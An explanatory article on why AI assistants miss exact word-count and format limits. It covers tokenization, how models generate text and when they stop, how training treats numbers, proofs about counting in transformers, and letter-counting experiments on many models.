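# Why AI assistants miss exact word, item and format limits, and what that shows about following specifications

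## What a request for exactly 100 words asks of a language model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often miss limits that a short program can check. A user who asks for a summary of exactly 100 words may get one that is accurate and readable but has 112. Similar misses happen with lists that should have seven items and letters that should have three paragraphs. These requests contain a quantitative instruction, meaning one that sets a number the answer must meet. That number is a constraint within a larger specification, which also includes the task and the evident purpose of the request.

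There are two main explanations for the misses. One is a capability gap, where the model cannot reliably do what the instruction requires in the way people run it. The other is a training incentive, where the model has the ability but doesn't use it because training rewarded something other than meeting the number. A model that cannot count needs a tool, while one that can count but doesn't may also be loose with other parts of a request.

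In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) asked for a summary of Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders in exactly 100 words. Their program counted 118 words in the answer, but splitting the same text at its spaces gives 109. The program seems to have counted seven possessives, such as "company's", as two words each and a pair of quotation marks as two more, which would explain the difference of nine. The answer was therefore 9 or 18 words too long, depending on what counts as a word.

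### Tokens, words and characters

A language model works on tokens rather than letters or words. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. Anthropic's *Tokens* uses the example "The tokenizer rocks.", which has three words and 20 characters. One typical tokenizer splits it into five tokens, because "tokenizer" becomes two tokens and the full stop is a separate token. The model also outputs tokens, which software turns back into text.

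OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of 75 words to 100 tokens. By that rule, a 100-word answer averages about 133 tokens. The actual number depends on which words the model picks, so the model cannot meet a word limit by writing a fixed number of tokens.

The sentence "The part-time clerk doesn't work after 6." has seven words if it is split at the spaces. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) count words this way in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, using a verifier (a program that decides whether an answer satisfies a constraint). The verifier in *Logical AI OS* (2026) counts every unbroken run of letters or digits as one word, which gives nine, since "part-time" and "doesn't" each become two. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits text by a fixed pattern before it forms tokens, as bearbearyu1223 (2025) explains in *Demystifying GPT-2's Pre-Tokenization*.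 The pattern separates "doesn" from "'t" and makes the hyphen and the full stop pieces of their own, so the sentence has at least eleven tokens.

The counting method can decide whether an answer passes. A text with exactly 100 words when split at spaces has 112 when each run of letters counts as a word, if it contains twelve simple contractions, possessives and hyphenated pairs. The method can also make a miss look smaller. When Akinfaderin and colleagues told the model to number each word as it wrote, their program counted 99 words in the new summary, one short of the target, but splitting at spaces gives 94.

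### Writing forwards, and stopping

*Understanding GPT tokenizers* (Willison, 2023) explains that language models convert text into integers, called tokens, and predict which should come next. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A model writing its answer straight out can only change what comes next, so it can't cut a clause from the middle as a person who had drafted 112 words could.

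The model also predicts where its answer ends. Lilly Tech Systems' *How Tokenization Works* lists special tokens that mark the end of a message or document. Writing stops when the model produces its end-of-answer token. To hit 100 words, the model has to give that token almost no probability at every earlier point and a very high one after the hundredth word. The hundredth word should also finish a sentence. If the model is at word 93 in a sentence that needs nineteen more, it can run on to 112 or stop mid-sentence. To avoid both, it had to adjust its wording a sentence earlier.

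Reasoning models are a partial exception because they write out their reasoning before the final answer and can include a draft in it. Users of OpenAI's reasoning models do not see this reasoning in the answer, though they pay for its tokens.

### What training teaches about numbers

Developers usually train an assistant in several stages, and the mix and order vary.

- **Pretraining** teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Very little of that text announces its own word count and then meets it.
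- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues on example requests with good answers. If nobody counted the words in those answers, the examples teach that "100 words" means roughly 100.
- **Preference training** moves the model towards answers that people or a learned judge rate higher. A reader comparing two summaries will seldom notice twelve extra words, and may like what they add.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** has a program check each answer, and the result of the check is the reward. The checks listed in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of this kind of training, include keeping an answer between a minimum and a maximum word count.

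RLVR is the only training stage that includes an exact count by design, though developers can add counts to the other stages. For example, Akinfaderin and colleagues describe earlier work that built preference data in which any answer that broke its length limit automatically lost the comparison.

### Four things the model has to get right

*From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (Yuan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides length control into identifying words, counting them, planning how many each part gets, and aligning the text with the limit while keeping its content complete. Identifying and counting together make up tracking, and aligning covers stopping and revising. The list assumes that the model has already taken in the requested number, which is a separate requirement.

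*Understanding the number.* The wording of a length limit has a large effect on whether a model meets it. Zhan and colleagues kept the tasks, targets and verifier fixed and changed only the phrasing. When told to answer "using exactly" five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet." When told to avoid any number of words other than five, it added "here" at the end and missed the target. Over 100 tasks, its success rate fell from 55% with the first phrasing to 5% with the second, while that of Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82% to 79%. Phrasing without negation also caused failures. Across nine models, a positive sentence with the number placed late lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points. Counting was equally hard in every version, so something else caused these drops, and the experiments do not establish what.

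The model must track how much it has written, an ability called length awareness. A model can fail at this even when it knows the requested number. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to end each text with its word count. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the number in the instruction even when its text had a different length. Yuan and colleagues measured tracking by having models insert running counts into a given text. They also replaced every word with the letter "A" to separate difficulty recognising words from difficulty counting them.

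A 100-word summary has room for perhaps five sentences, so the model must choose what to leave out before it starts. Yuan and colleagues asked models to divide a target length among the parts of an answer, and the planned lengths usually added up to nearly the right total. That arithmetic is easy, but to keep to the plan, a model must still track how many words it has written.

A model can try to meet a word limit by stopping at the right point or by revising. Yuan and colleagues found that writing out a running count at short intervals disrupted the content and made models stop too early. Revising requires a draft that the model can still change. Zhang and colleagues observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, writing a draft, counting the words and trying again. This helped somewhat with short limits but failed with long ones.

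Yuan and colleagues rank counting as the largest source of error, followed by identifying, aligning and planning. The ranking deserves some caution because they tested each ability separately and then divided the total error in proportion to the results, so it partly reflects how hard each test was. The models they tested, GPT-4o and others of its time, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

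### "Exactly", "at most" and "at least"

An answer of 112 words fails a request for "exactly 100 words" or "at most 100", but meets a request for "at least 100". A model that can't count can satisfy "at most 100" by writing about 60 words, so meeting that limit is weak evidence that the model tracks length. "At least 8,000" is harder, but it mostly tests whether the model can keep writing. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 75 out of 100 for exact lengths, compared with 99.5 for upper limits and 97 for lower limits.

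Zhan and colleagues found that six models met a range more often than an exact count. The models complied 89% of the time when asked for 8 to 12 words, but averaged about 47% on exact counts.

"About 100 words" needs a tolerance before anyone can check it. The grading rules in *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) allow 10% either way, so a 112-word answer still fails. Zhang and colleagues instead give partial credit, and they deduct less for long answers because a reader can delete the surplus. An overlong answer earns 100·e^(−2d) points and a short one earns 100·e^(−5d), where d is the fractional error, so 112 words earn 79 points and 88 words earn 55.

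People often leave the type of limit unstated. "Summarise in 100 words" could mean any of these, and models seem to treat a number on its own as approximate. *BeLLMan* (2025) reports that adding the word "exactly" brought summaries by Google's Gemma 3 markedly closer to the target length. Users also ask for the wrong type. In a 2023 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why is my GPT not following directions for word count?*, a user demands exactly 43 words and gets 35, then 34, 38 and 41. The user chose that number because an image generator had a 43-word limit, which all four replies would have met.

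### What each explanation predicts

Missed limits have two other explanations besides the capability gap and the training incentive. The first is that a model writing in one pass might count well and still miss, because it cannot go back and repair a sentence. This is a narrow capability gap, and it disappears when the model may revise. The second is that instructions can be ambiguous or compete, so models count words by a different rule or put another demand, such as covering six topics, ahead of a 50-word limit.

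| Explanation | Direction of errors | Growth with the number | Effect of an outside counter | Effect of a little targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Both ways, or one way if the model misjudges length consistently | Errors grow as the text gets longer | Large gain | Small gain, mostly at practised lengths |
| Training incentive | Towards the length that training rewarded | Depends on distance from that length | Little gain if the model ignores the count | Large, quick gain that carries over to new lengths |
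| One pass, no revision | Either side, by part of a sentence | Roughly constant in words | Some gain during writing, more if the model may then revise | Some gain, through better-planned endings |
| Ambiguous or competing instructions | Towards the other reading or demand | Roughly constant as a percentage for word rules | Gain only if the counter uses the verifier's rule | Quick gain once examples show the rule |

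We can partly infer how a model miscounts from how fast its errors grow with the length of the text. If it made small, independent slips at each word, its typical error would rise with the square root of the length, so a text 100 times longer would be off by ten times as many words. If it steadily overlooked one word in twenty, it would be off by five words at 100 and 500 at 10,000.

Several of these predictions overlap. Improvement after training fits both main explanations, since training may teach a model to count or may lead it to use a counting ability it already had. Testing the model at lengths it did not practise is more informative. If a model trained only on requests for 50 and 100 words also does well at 350, that suggests it could already count, whereas improvement only at the practised lengths suggests it learned a narrow new skill. Success at 350 words would not settle the question,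 though, because a model that had learned a general counting method from scratch could also succeed there.

The direction of the errors is just as hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that models ran over short limits and fell under long ones, as a pull towards a habitual length would produce. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) also suggests habit, because it lists a word count close to the model's natural length among the prompt changes that often fail to fix the length. But in Zhang and colleagues' examples, the models also underestimated the length of their short texts and overestimated the length of their long ones. A model that estimates its 112-word text at 100 words will stop there even without a pull towards writing more.

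An outside counter should be a cleaner test because it tracks the length and leaves the rest to the model. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a running word count after each sentence as models summarised government reports. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share of summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%. Tracking was therefore a large part of the problem, but about half the summaries still missed the target. As the title of *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) suggests, an accurate count does not guarantee that a model will meet the limit. The running count also reminds the model of the limit, which could help if the model had simply neglected it. Inserting reminders without a count would separate the two effects.

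Asking a model to count the words in a finished text avoids some of this confusion, because a habit of writing long answers doesn't affect the count.

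## What proofs say about counting in transformers

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a fixed stack of layers. The design has a precise mathematical description, so researchers can prove that some transformer could perform a given computation, or that none could, whatever its training. Several papers give explicit designs that count exactly, so there can be no proof that transformers are unable to count to 100. Such a proof would have made missed word limits a capability gap. Other papers prove limits, mostly on harder counting tasks or much longer texts.

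### Attention takes an average

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, whose length, *d*, is the embedding dimension. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each token's list separately. In a model that writes text, for each token, attention scores that token and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' lists.

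When all scores are equal, attention takes a plain average over the tokens. Suppose one entry of each embedding is 1 for "a" and 0 for anything else. In the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the average of that entry at the last token is 4/9. Writing the whole sequence twice doubles the count of "a" to 8, but the average is still 4/9. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that attention without information about position can give proportions but not counts. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the problem to softmax, because weights that must add up to 1 hide the length of the sequence.

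The remedy is to recover the length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a construction that does this with a token that occurs exactly once, such as a start marker. An entry that is 1 for the marker and 0 elsewhere averages to 1/(*n* + 1) over the marker and *n* other tokens. In the example, the averages are now 4/10 for "a" and 1/10 for the marker, and their ratio is the count, 4. Testing for a fixed number doesn't require division. For instance, "a" has occurred at least four times if its average minus four times the marker's average is not negative. Positional encodings, which tell the model where each token is, can also supply the length. Language models normally have positional encodings, a start marker or both, so averaging alone does not stop them from counting.

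### Too many tokens for the dimensions

Yehudai and colleagues study a task they call query count, in which the model must count how many times the last token of a sequence occurs in it. For the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the answer is 4. They ask how the difficulty depends on the embedding dimension *d*, the vocabulary size *m* and the sequence length *n*.

If *d* is at least *m*, each token can have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. With four dimensions, "a" can be (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" can be (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The nine embeddings then add up to (4, 2, 2, 1), a histogram of the sequence. Attention outputs this histogram divided by nine, and multiplying by the sequence length recovers the counts. The feed-forward part then uses the last token to select that token's count. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a single layer can do this without error for any *n*.

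Real vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, while embeddings have a few thousand entries, so most tokens must share directions. Suppose the four tokens have only two dimensions, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.707, 0.707) and d = (−0.707, 0.707). The total is now (4.707, 4.121). To read off the count of "a", the model multiplies the total by the embedding of "a", entry by entry, and adds the results. This gives 4.707, which rounds to 5 instead of the correct 4, because the two "c" tokens added 1.414 and "d" subtracted 0.707. Other readouts are worse. The count for "c" comes out at 6.24, although "c" occurs only twice.

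Better embeddings can reduce the interference but not remove it. When *m* is at least 2*d*, some pair of unit-length embeddings must overlap by at least 1/√(2*d* − 1). Yehudai and colleagues build a worst case from such a pair, with *c* copies of the query token and *n* − *c* copies of the other. The histogram readout is then wrong by at least (*n* − *c*)/√(2*d* − 1). They state the theorem for equally common tokens and *n* equal to *d*, where this error grows in proportion to √*n*. If *d* stays fixed as the text gets longer, the same formula gives an error that grows in proportion to *n*.

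For a text of 100 tokens split equally between two distinct tokens, the formula gives a minimum error of 3.5 at 100 dimensions and 0.55 at 4,096. Above about 5,000 dimensions, the minimum falls below 0.5, which rounding can remove. A particular set of embeddings may produce a larger error, but texts made of only two tokens with badly overlapping embeddings are unusual. At 100 tokens, the theorem therefore doesn't require large errors in models of realistic size.

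### Counting by attention instead

In a second design, which doesn't use the histogram, Yehudai and colleagues set the attention scores so that nearly all the weight goes to copies of the query token. If there are *c* copies, each gets a weight of about 1/*c*, which is 0.25 for "a" in the example. A tag on the last token lets the model pick out that token's weight, and the feed-forward part turns 0.25 back into 4. This works for any vocabulary if *d* is larger than log *m*.

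The last step is difficult because the weights get closer together as the count rises. The weights for one and two copies are 1 and 0.5, but those for 99 and 100 copies are 0.0101 and 0.0100. The feed-forward part computes a curve made of straight pieces, and it needs a new piece every few counts to follow 1/*x* closely enough. Its width must therefore grow in proportion to *n*, so no model of fixed size can count this way in arbitrarily long texts. For *n* = 100, though, the construction uses 400 hidden units, four per possible count, and even small language models have feed-forward layers with thousands of units.

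Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit for transformers of any depth, whichever method they use. In a crowded space, some two tokens have almost the same embedding. A sequence of *N* copies of one token needs a very different answer depending on which of the two comes last in the query, yet the inputs barely differ. A network that can stretch small differences only by a limited factor must get one of the cases wrong. Its error is at least

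*N*/2 − *S*·*R*/(*m*^(1/*d*) − 1),

where *R* is the maximum length of an embedding and *S* is the most that the whole network can stretch a difference. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, 1/(*m*^(1/*d*) − 1) is about 355. For *N* = 100 the minimum error is thus 50 − 355·*S*·*R*, which is negative unless *S*·*R* is below about 0.14. A negative minimum rules nothing out. The formula matters when the vocabulary is enormous for the number of dimensions or when the sequence is very long.

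Finding the count of the most common token is harder, because the model must compare all the tallies. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer, however large its weights, can solve the task only if the product of its embedding dimension, number of attention heads and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to *n* or *m*, whichever is smaller. The proof treats attention as a channel between two people who each hold half of the sequence, and finds the minimum information they must exchange. The argument does not extend to deeper models, where every token can carry part of the message.

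To test whether these limits appear in training, the same researchers trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on random sequences of 50, 100 or 200 tokens, with vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. The models counted well with small vocabularies and got steadily worse as the vocabulary grew, until they did no better than guessing the average count. More dimensions, layers and attention heads each delayed the decline. The paper describes a sharp transition at *d* = *m*, but a steady decline that extra layers can postpone looks more like growing interference than a hard limit.

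They also trained models on 50-token sequences with a vocabulary of 32 and tested them on up to 400 tokens. Errors rose sharply as soon as the sequences were longer than those in training. Crowding can't be the whole reason, because a histogram would have worked at every length with at least 32 dimensions. Either the models had not learned that solution or they failed on unfamiliar positions. The models used a separately learned encoding for each position, so the encodings past the fiftieth were never trained.

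### Fixed depth, and what written steps add

A transformer has the same number of layers for a text of ten tokens and one of ten thousand. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what follows from this by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. Two classes of problems matter here:

- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Deciding whether more than half of the inputs are 1 is not among them.
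- **TC⁰** also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps stays within the circuit class AC⁰ if its numbers have a constant number of bits, and within TC⁰ if the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the text's length. TC⁰ circuits include majority gates, which can compare counts, so fixed depth does not prevent counting. Limited precision does in the long run, but a count up to 100 fits in seven bits. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, whose values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. If a text has 100 words in 133 tokens, bf16 can distinguish its average of 100/133 words per token from 101/133. Neighbouring averages in that range start to merge beyond 256 tokens, unless the model spreads the count over several vector entries.

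Fixed depth does restrict tasks where each step depends on the result of the previous one, such as tracking five objects through a long series of swaps. Researchers widely believe that such tasks lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can do these tasks for every length in a single pass.

Writing intermediate steps lifts the restriction, because each pass through the layers can start from what the last one wrote down. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of length *n*. A number of steps proportional to log *n* adds little, but a number proportional to *n* is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, which handles the five objects, and also machines that keep counters. If the number of steps may be any polynomial in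 *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also finds that steps proportional to *n* are enough to simulate any finite-state machine.

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention that ignores all but the highest-scoring tokens. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. They proved that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate a machine made of counters by writing out intermediate steps. They also proved that, with relative positional encodings and no limit on the number of steps, these transformers can compute anything a computer can.

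If a model writes a running total as it counts words, it only has to read the last number and add one, which is why countdown prompts are a natural aid. A 100-word summary also has more than 100 tokens, but they are ordinary prose and don't record a total, so at each token the model has to work out the count again by attending to everything before it. A reasoning model can keep a total in its reasoning.

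### What transformers provably can count

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove the broadest positive result for models that answer at once. They show that softmax transformers can decide any property that can be expressed as a combination of polynomial inequalities on the number of times each symbol occurs. "Exactly 100 occurrences of 'a'" qualifies, because it means more than 99 and fewer than 101. Much more complicated conditions also qualify, such as whether the number of "a" times the number of "b" exceeds the number of "c".

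The construction needs no positional encodings. An end marker occurs once, so it supplies 1/(*n* + 1), as the start marker did earlier. One round of averaging gives the frequency of every symbol. To multiply the frequencies of "a" and "b", a feed-forward layer keeps the frequency of "a" at each "b" and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging these values gives the product. A polynomial of degree *k* takes at most *k* attention layers, so "exactly 100", which has degree 1, takes one.

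This doesn't contradict the theorems on crowding, because the construction gives each symbol its own perpendicular direction. The paper's experiments also avoid crowding, with two symbols and 32 dimensions. Sälzer and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether the number of "b"s was at most the number of "a"s raised to a power from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on sequences of up to 500 symbols, the lengths used in training, and at least 94% on sequences of 501 to 1,000, so some of what the models learned carried over to longer sequences. But these were yes-or-no comparisons, and a model can get most of them right from a good estimate of the two counts.

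Some simple-looking properties are much harder to learn. PARITY, the problem of deciding whether "a" occurs an even number of times, depends on every symbol, and earlier work found that transformers struggle to learn it. Jiang and colleagues show that written steps make PARITY expressible in the setting where their learning guarantee applies. A model could write "odd" or "even" after each symbol and look back only at the last of these labels.

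### From counting symbols to stopping at 100 words

Query count requires the model to keep the tallies of different tokens separate, while a word limit needs only one tally, of all the words in the answer so far. A single entry of the embedding could be 1 for tokens that start a word and 0 for the rest, so the size of the vocabulary would hardly matter. The crowding theorems therefore describe a harder problem than counting the words in a 100-word summary.

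*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) comes closer to that problem. It proves that attention restricted to earlier tokens can compute a running count at every position, in the form of the count divided by the position plus one. It also translates formulas built from such counts into softmax transformers. One such formula, "The number of word starts since the answer began is 100", nests two counts, one to detect that the answer has begun and one for its words, and needs only a few layers. A model that must handle any target from 1 to 500 could have a separate test for each. So a transformer can detect when to stop, but none of these theorems covers the planning needed to make a sentence end there.

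One proven limit does appear below 100 tokens. Barbero and colleagues compared two sequences that differ only in that one repeats the last token once more. They proved that if positional information fades with distance, the model's final representations of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. At finite precision the representations eventually become identical, and the model cannot give the two sequences different answers. In Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, the difference was close to the limit of precision after about 50 repetitions of the digit 1. It shrank more slowly with varied digits. Ordinary prose almost never repeats one token 50 times, so this result explains failures to count long runs of a symbol better than it explains a summary with 112 words.

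A proof that a solution exists does not show that training finds it. The best theory on this point concerns C-RASP, a small formal language for programs that count and compare. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) summarises the results. Under a formal model of training, transformers that learn a task C-RASP can express also handle longer inputs than they were trained on. In experiments, they fail to do so on tasks outside C-RASP, such as PARITY. C-RASP can express the test for the hundredth word, so the positive result covers it. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the formal model as idealised. The model guarantees that a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs eventually settles on one general algorithm. It also assumes training on the counting task itself, which is at most a small part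 of an assistant's training.

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested what small transformers learn from training on a task close to tracking one's own position. The models were trained to count a row of identical symbols, outputting 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 50. With three of the five methods tested for encoding position, the models were perfect up to 50 but scored 0% from 51 to 100, even though training had included the number words up to 100 in order and, through random shifts in the position numbers, the later positions. The models with no positional encoding, and those with RoPE, a method common in current models, scored 2% even within the trained range. RoPE changes only the attention weights, and any weighted average of identical symbols is the same, so without a start marker the model outputs the same number everywhere and is right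 once in 50 times.

A four-layer model with RoPE did count past 50 when Chang and Bisk started the count from a random number instead of 1. It reached 99% on counts of 51 to 100, but failed when the test sequences were four times as long as those in training. So whether a transformer learns to count depends on its positional scheme and on details of the training data that the existence proofs leave out.

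Unlike a model trained only on lengths up to 50, an assistant asked for 100 words has processed countless texts longer than that. But its training may not have required it to keep a count, or to use the count to decide when to stop. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports trained models that represent the correct count internally but fail to output it, an error that none of these theorems describes.

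## Counting experiments and the effect of tokenization

The simplest way to test whether a trained model can count is to give it a finished text and ask how many of something the text contains. The best-known example is asking how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", which GPT-4 and other models of its time often got wrong. This is a poor test of counting because the model doesn't receive the letters, although many people took the errors as proof that language models can't count.

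### Letters inside tokens

A tokenizer may split "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry". The model receives "berry" as a number that gives the token's place in the vocabulary, not its spelling, so the number doesn't show that the token contains two r's. A model can learn this in training, for example from texts that spell words out, but ordinary prose rarely mentions it. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) calls such knowledge token awareness. Without it, even a model that counts perfectly will fail to count the r's in "strawberry", because it doesn't know how many each token contains.

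GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had to count one letter in random strings made of two different letters, such as a's and b's. The strings were written in four ways. In a plain string like "abaab", two to four letters usually merge into one token. Spaces or commas keep the letters apart, although a letter may still share its token with the separator. Quotation marks and commas together give each letter its own token. The model either answered at once or wrote down a running count after each letter. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly, over 1,000 strings for each length.

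| Format | 10–20 letters, answering at once | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, answering at once | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30% | 46% | 6% | 2% |
| Spaces | 46% | 58% | 8% | 11% |
| Commas | 56% | 55% | 10% | 28% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 51% | 97% | 8% | 56% |

On the longer strings, giving each letter its own token barely changed accuracy when the model answered immediately, and writing out steps slightly lowered accuracy on the plain string. Doing both raised accuracy to 56%. To count a plain string step by step, the model has to spell out each token, and every token it misreads introduces an error into the count. The wrong answers fit this explanation. On long plain strings, they were all too low, as if the model had missed the a's in a token such as "abaa". With each letter in its own token, most were only one to three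 too low.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model, counted the a's correctly in 51% of plain strings of 30 to 40 letters and in 91% of those with commas. With quotation marks it reached only 87%, which Zhang, Cao and You attribute to the longer written working that the extra tokens require. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with tokens, because the formats also differ in other ways. For example, a list of quoted letters looks like data in a computer program, and models may have learned to go through such lists item by item.

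A follow-up paper, *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), found similar effects in other tasks. GPT-4o mini sorted five to ten digits correctly 84% of the time when they were given as a list and 56% when given as a string. It reversed 10 to 15 random letters correctly 38% of the time as a list and 9% as a string. It sorted 15 to 20 letters correctly only about 1% of the time in either format, so separate tokens don't help when the task is too long for the model. The paper also reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was only about 50% accurate on strings of 30 to 40 characters.

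Tokenization seems to matter much less once the items are separate. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had 16 models, several of them released in 2026, count the symbols in a row of one repeated symbol, and varied the symbol and the separator. The number of tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation in how far a given model could count. In six open models they ran themselves, it explained about 20%.

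Accuracy also depends on which letter is being counted. In strings of 80 to 100 separate letters, GPT-4o mini counted z's correctly 62% of the time but e's only 52%. Zhang, Cao and You suggest that common letters have more meanings, which distract the model. However, *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes letter-counting errors to the difficulty of tracking repeats, not to how common the tokens are. "Strawberry" combines this difficulty with that of tokenization, because it has three r's and they are inside larger tokens.

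Tokenization therefore explains many mistakes with letters and character limits, such as a 280-character post. It explains a few mistakes with words, mainly where a hyphen or an apostrophe makes the boundary unclear. The first token of an English word usually includes the space before it, so a model can learn to recognise where most words begin. Bullet points and paragraphs are easier still, because a line break, a dash or a number marks each new one. Tokenization does not explain why a model writes six bullets instead of five, or four paragraphs instead of three.

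### Counting identical letters until the count fails

A row of identical letters separated by commas avoids most tokenization problems. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), the first version of the same study, Dai and Fan had 126 model variants count rows such as "a, a, a, a". The models had no tools, and the prompt asked for an exact count and allowed only a single integer as the answer. The test started with 16 rows of about 32 letters and continued with longer rows as long as a model's average error stayed below 5% of the length.

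By this measure, Claude Opus 4 could count to 2,176, GPT-5.4 to 608 and GPT-4o to 88. The 5% tolerance is generous, since at 2,176 letters a model can still pass with an average error of more than 100.

The revised version of the study measures exact counting. It tests one length after another, starting with one letter, and defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which its answer is exactly right more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 letters. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The table gives the capacities of some well-known models that can run with or without reasoning.

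| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 131 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

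Among models measured in only one mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) reached 518, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-4o reached 50. Repeating the test can change a model's result by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little. Larger differences show that newer models don't always count further. The median rose only from 35 for the four models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026.

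Up to its capacity, a model makes only a few isolated errors. Accuracy then falls from above 80% to below 20% over a range that is typically a tenth of the capacity. In repeated tests of Claude Fable 5, the drop occurred between 313 and 345 letters.

Past that point, models often answer with a round number. In the first version of the study, the answers included 500, 1,000 and 2,000 even when the true count was far away, and 500 was the most common. The revised version also reports answers that are off by a fixed round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past the boundary, and its last digit was usually right. This doesn't look like guessing. Since the model reasons before it answers, it may have dropped the hundred in its written working.

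In the first version, 501 of 9,797 answers (5%) were not a valid single number. In *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, Dai and Fan take this as a sign that models lose control of the required format when they lose count. The breakdown in their supplement suggests a milder reading. In 266 of the 501 answers, the model counted step by step or explained the result, and 305 of the 501 still contained a readable integer. Another 141 were blank, 28 copied the row back and 27 ran out of tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 216 of the 501, and all 216 contained a readable integer.

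The prompt required an exact count but didn't allow the written working that might help produce one. Models that wrote out their counting anyway broke the format rule, but they may have done so to get the number right. In the revised study, 3,887 of 45,287 answers broke the format. More than half of those were blank, however, mostly because a reasoning model had used up its token allowance before reaching an answer.

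### Why reasoning seldom helps with identical letters

A model that reasons first could in principle number the letters one by one. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Sixteen models had run out of tokens before they failed at counting. Quadrupling their token allowance raised the median change to only one letter, though ten still did not reach a clear counting limit. Results varied between models, with capacity rising by more than half in seven and falling by more than a third in two.

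Dai and Fan classified the written reasoning behind 697 wrong answers and found that in 434 of them, the final number did not follow from it. In the largest group, with 247 cases, the model copied the row or wrote a numbered list and then counted its own text instead of the row in the prompt. One model's numbering reached 1,000 before it wrote that it still had to count the actual string.

Chang and Bisk define counting as matching a number word to the size of a set, and they treat reciting the number words in order as only a prerequisite. The model that went on to 1,000 recited the numbers correctly but no longer matched them to the letters. Chang and Bisk also describe how children learn the numbers from one to about five separately and then generalise to all numbers. Most of the small transformers they trained on counts up to 50 never generalised in this way. The sharp boundaries in commercial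 models would make sense if those models had also learned a range of familiar counts and no general method. Nobody has tested this, and a test would require knowing what the models saw in training.

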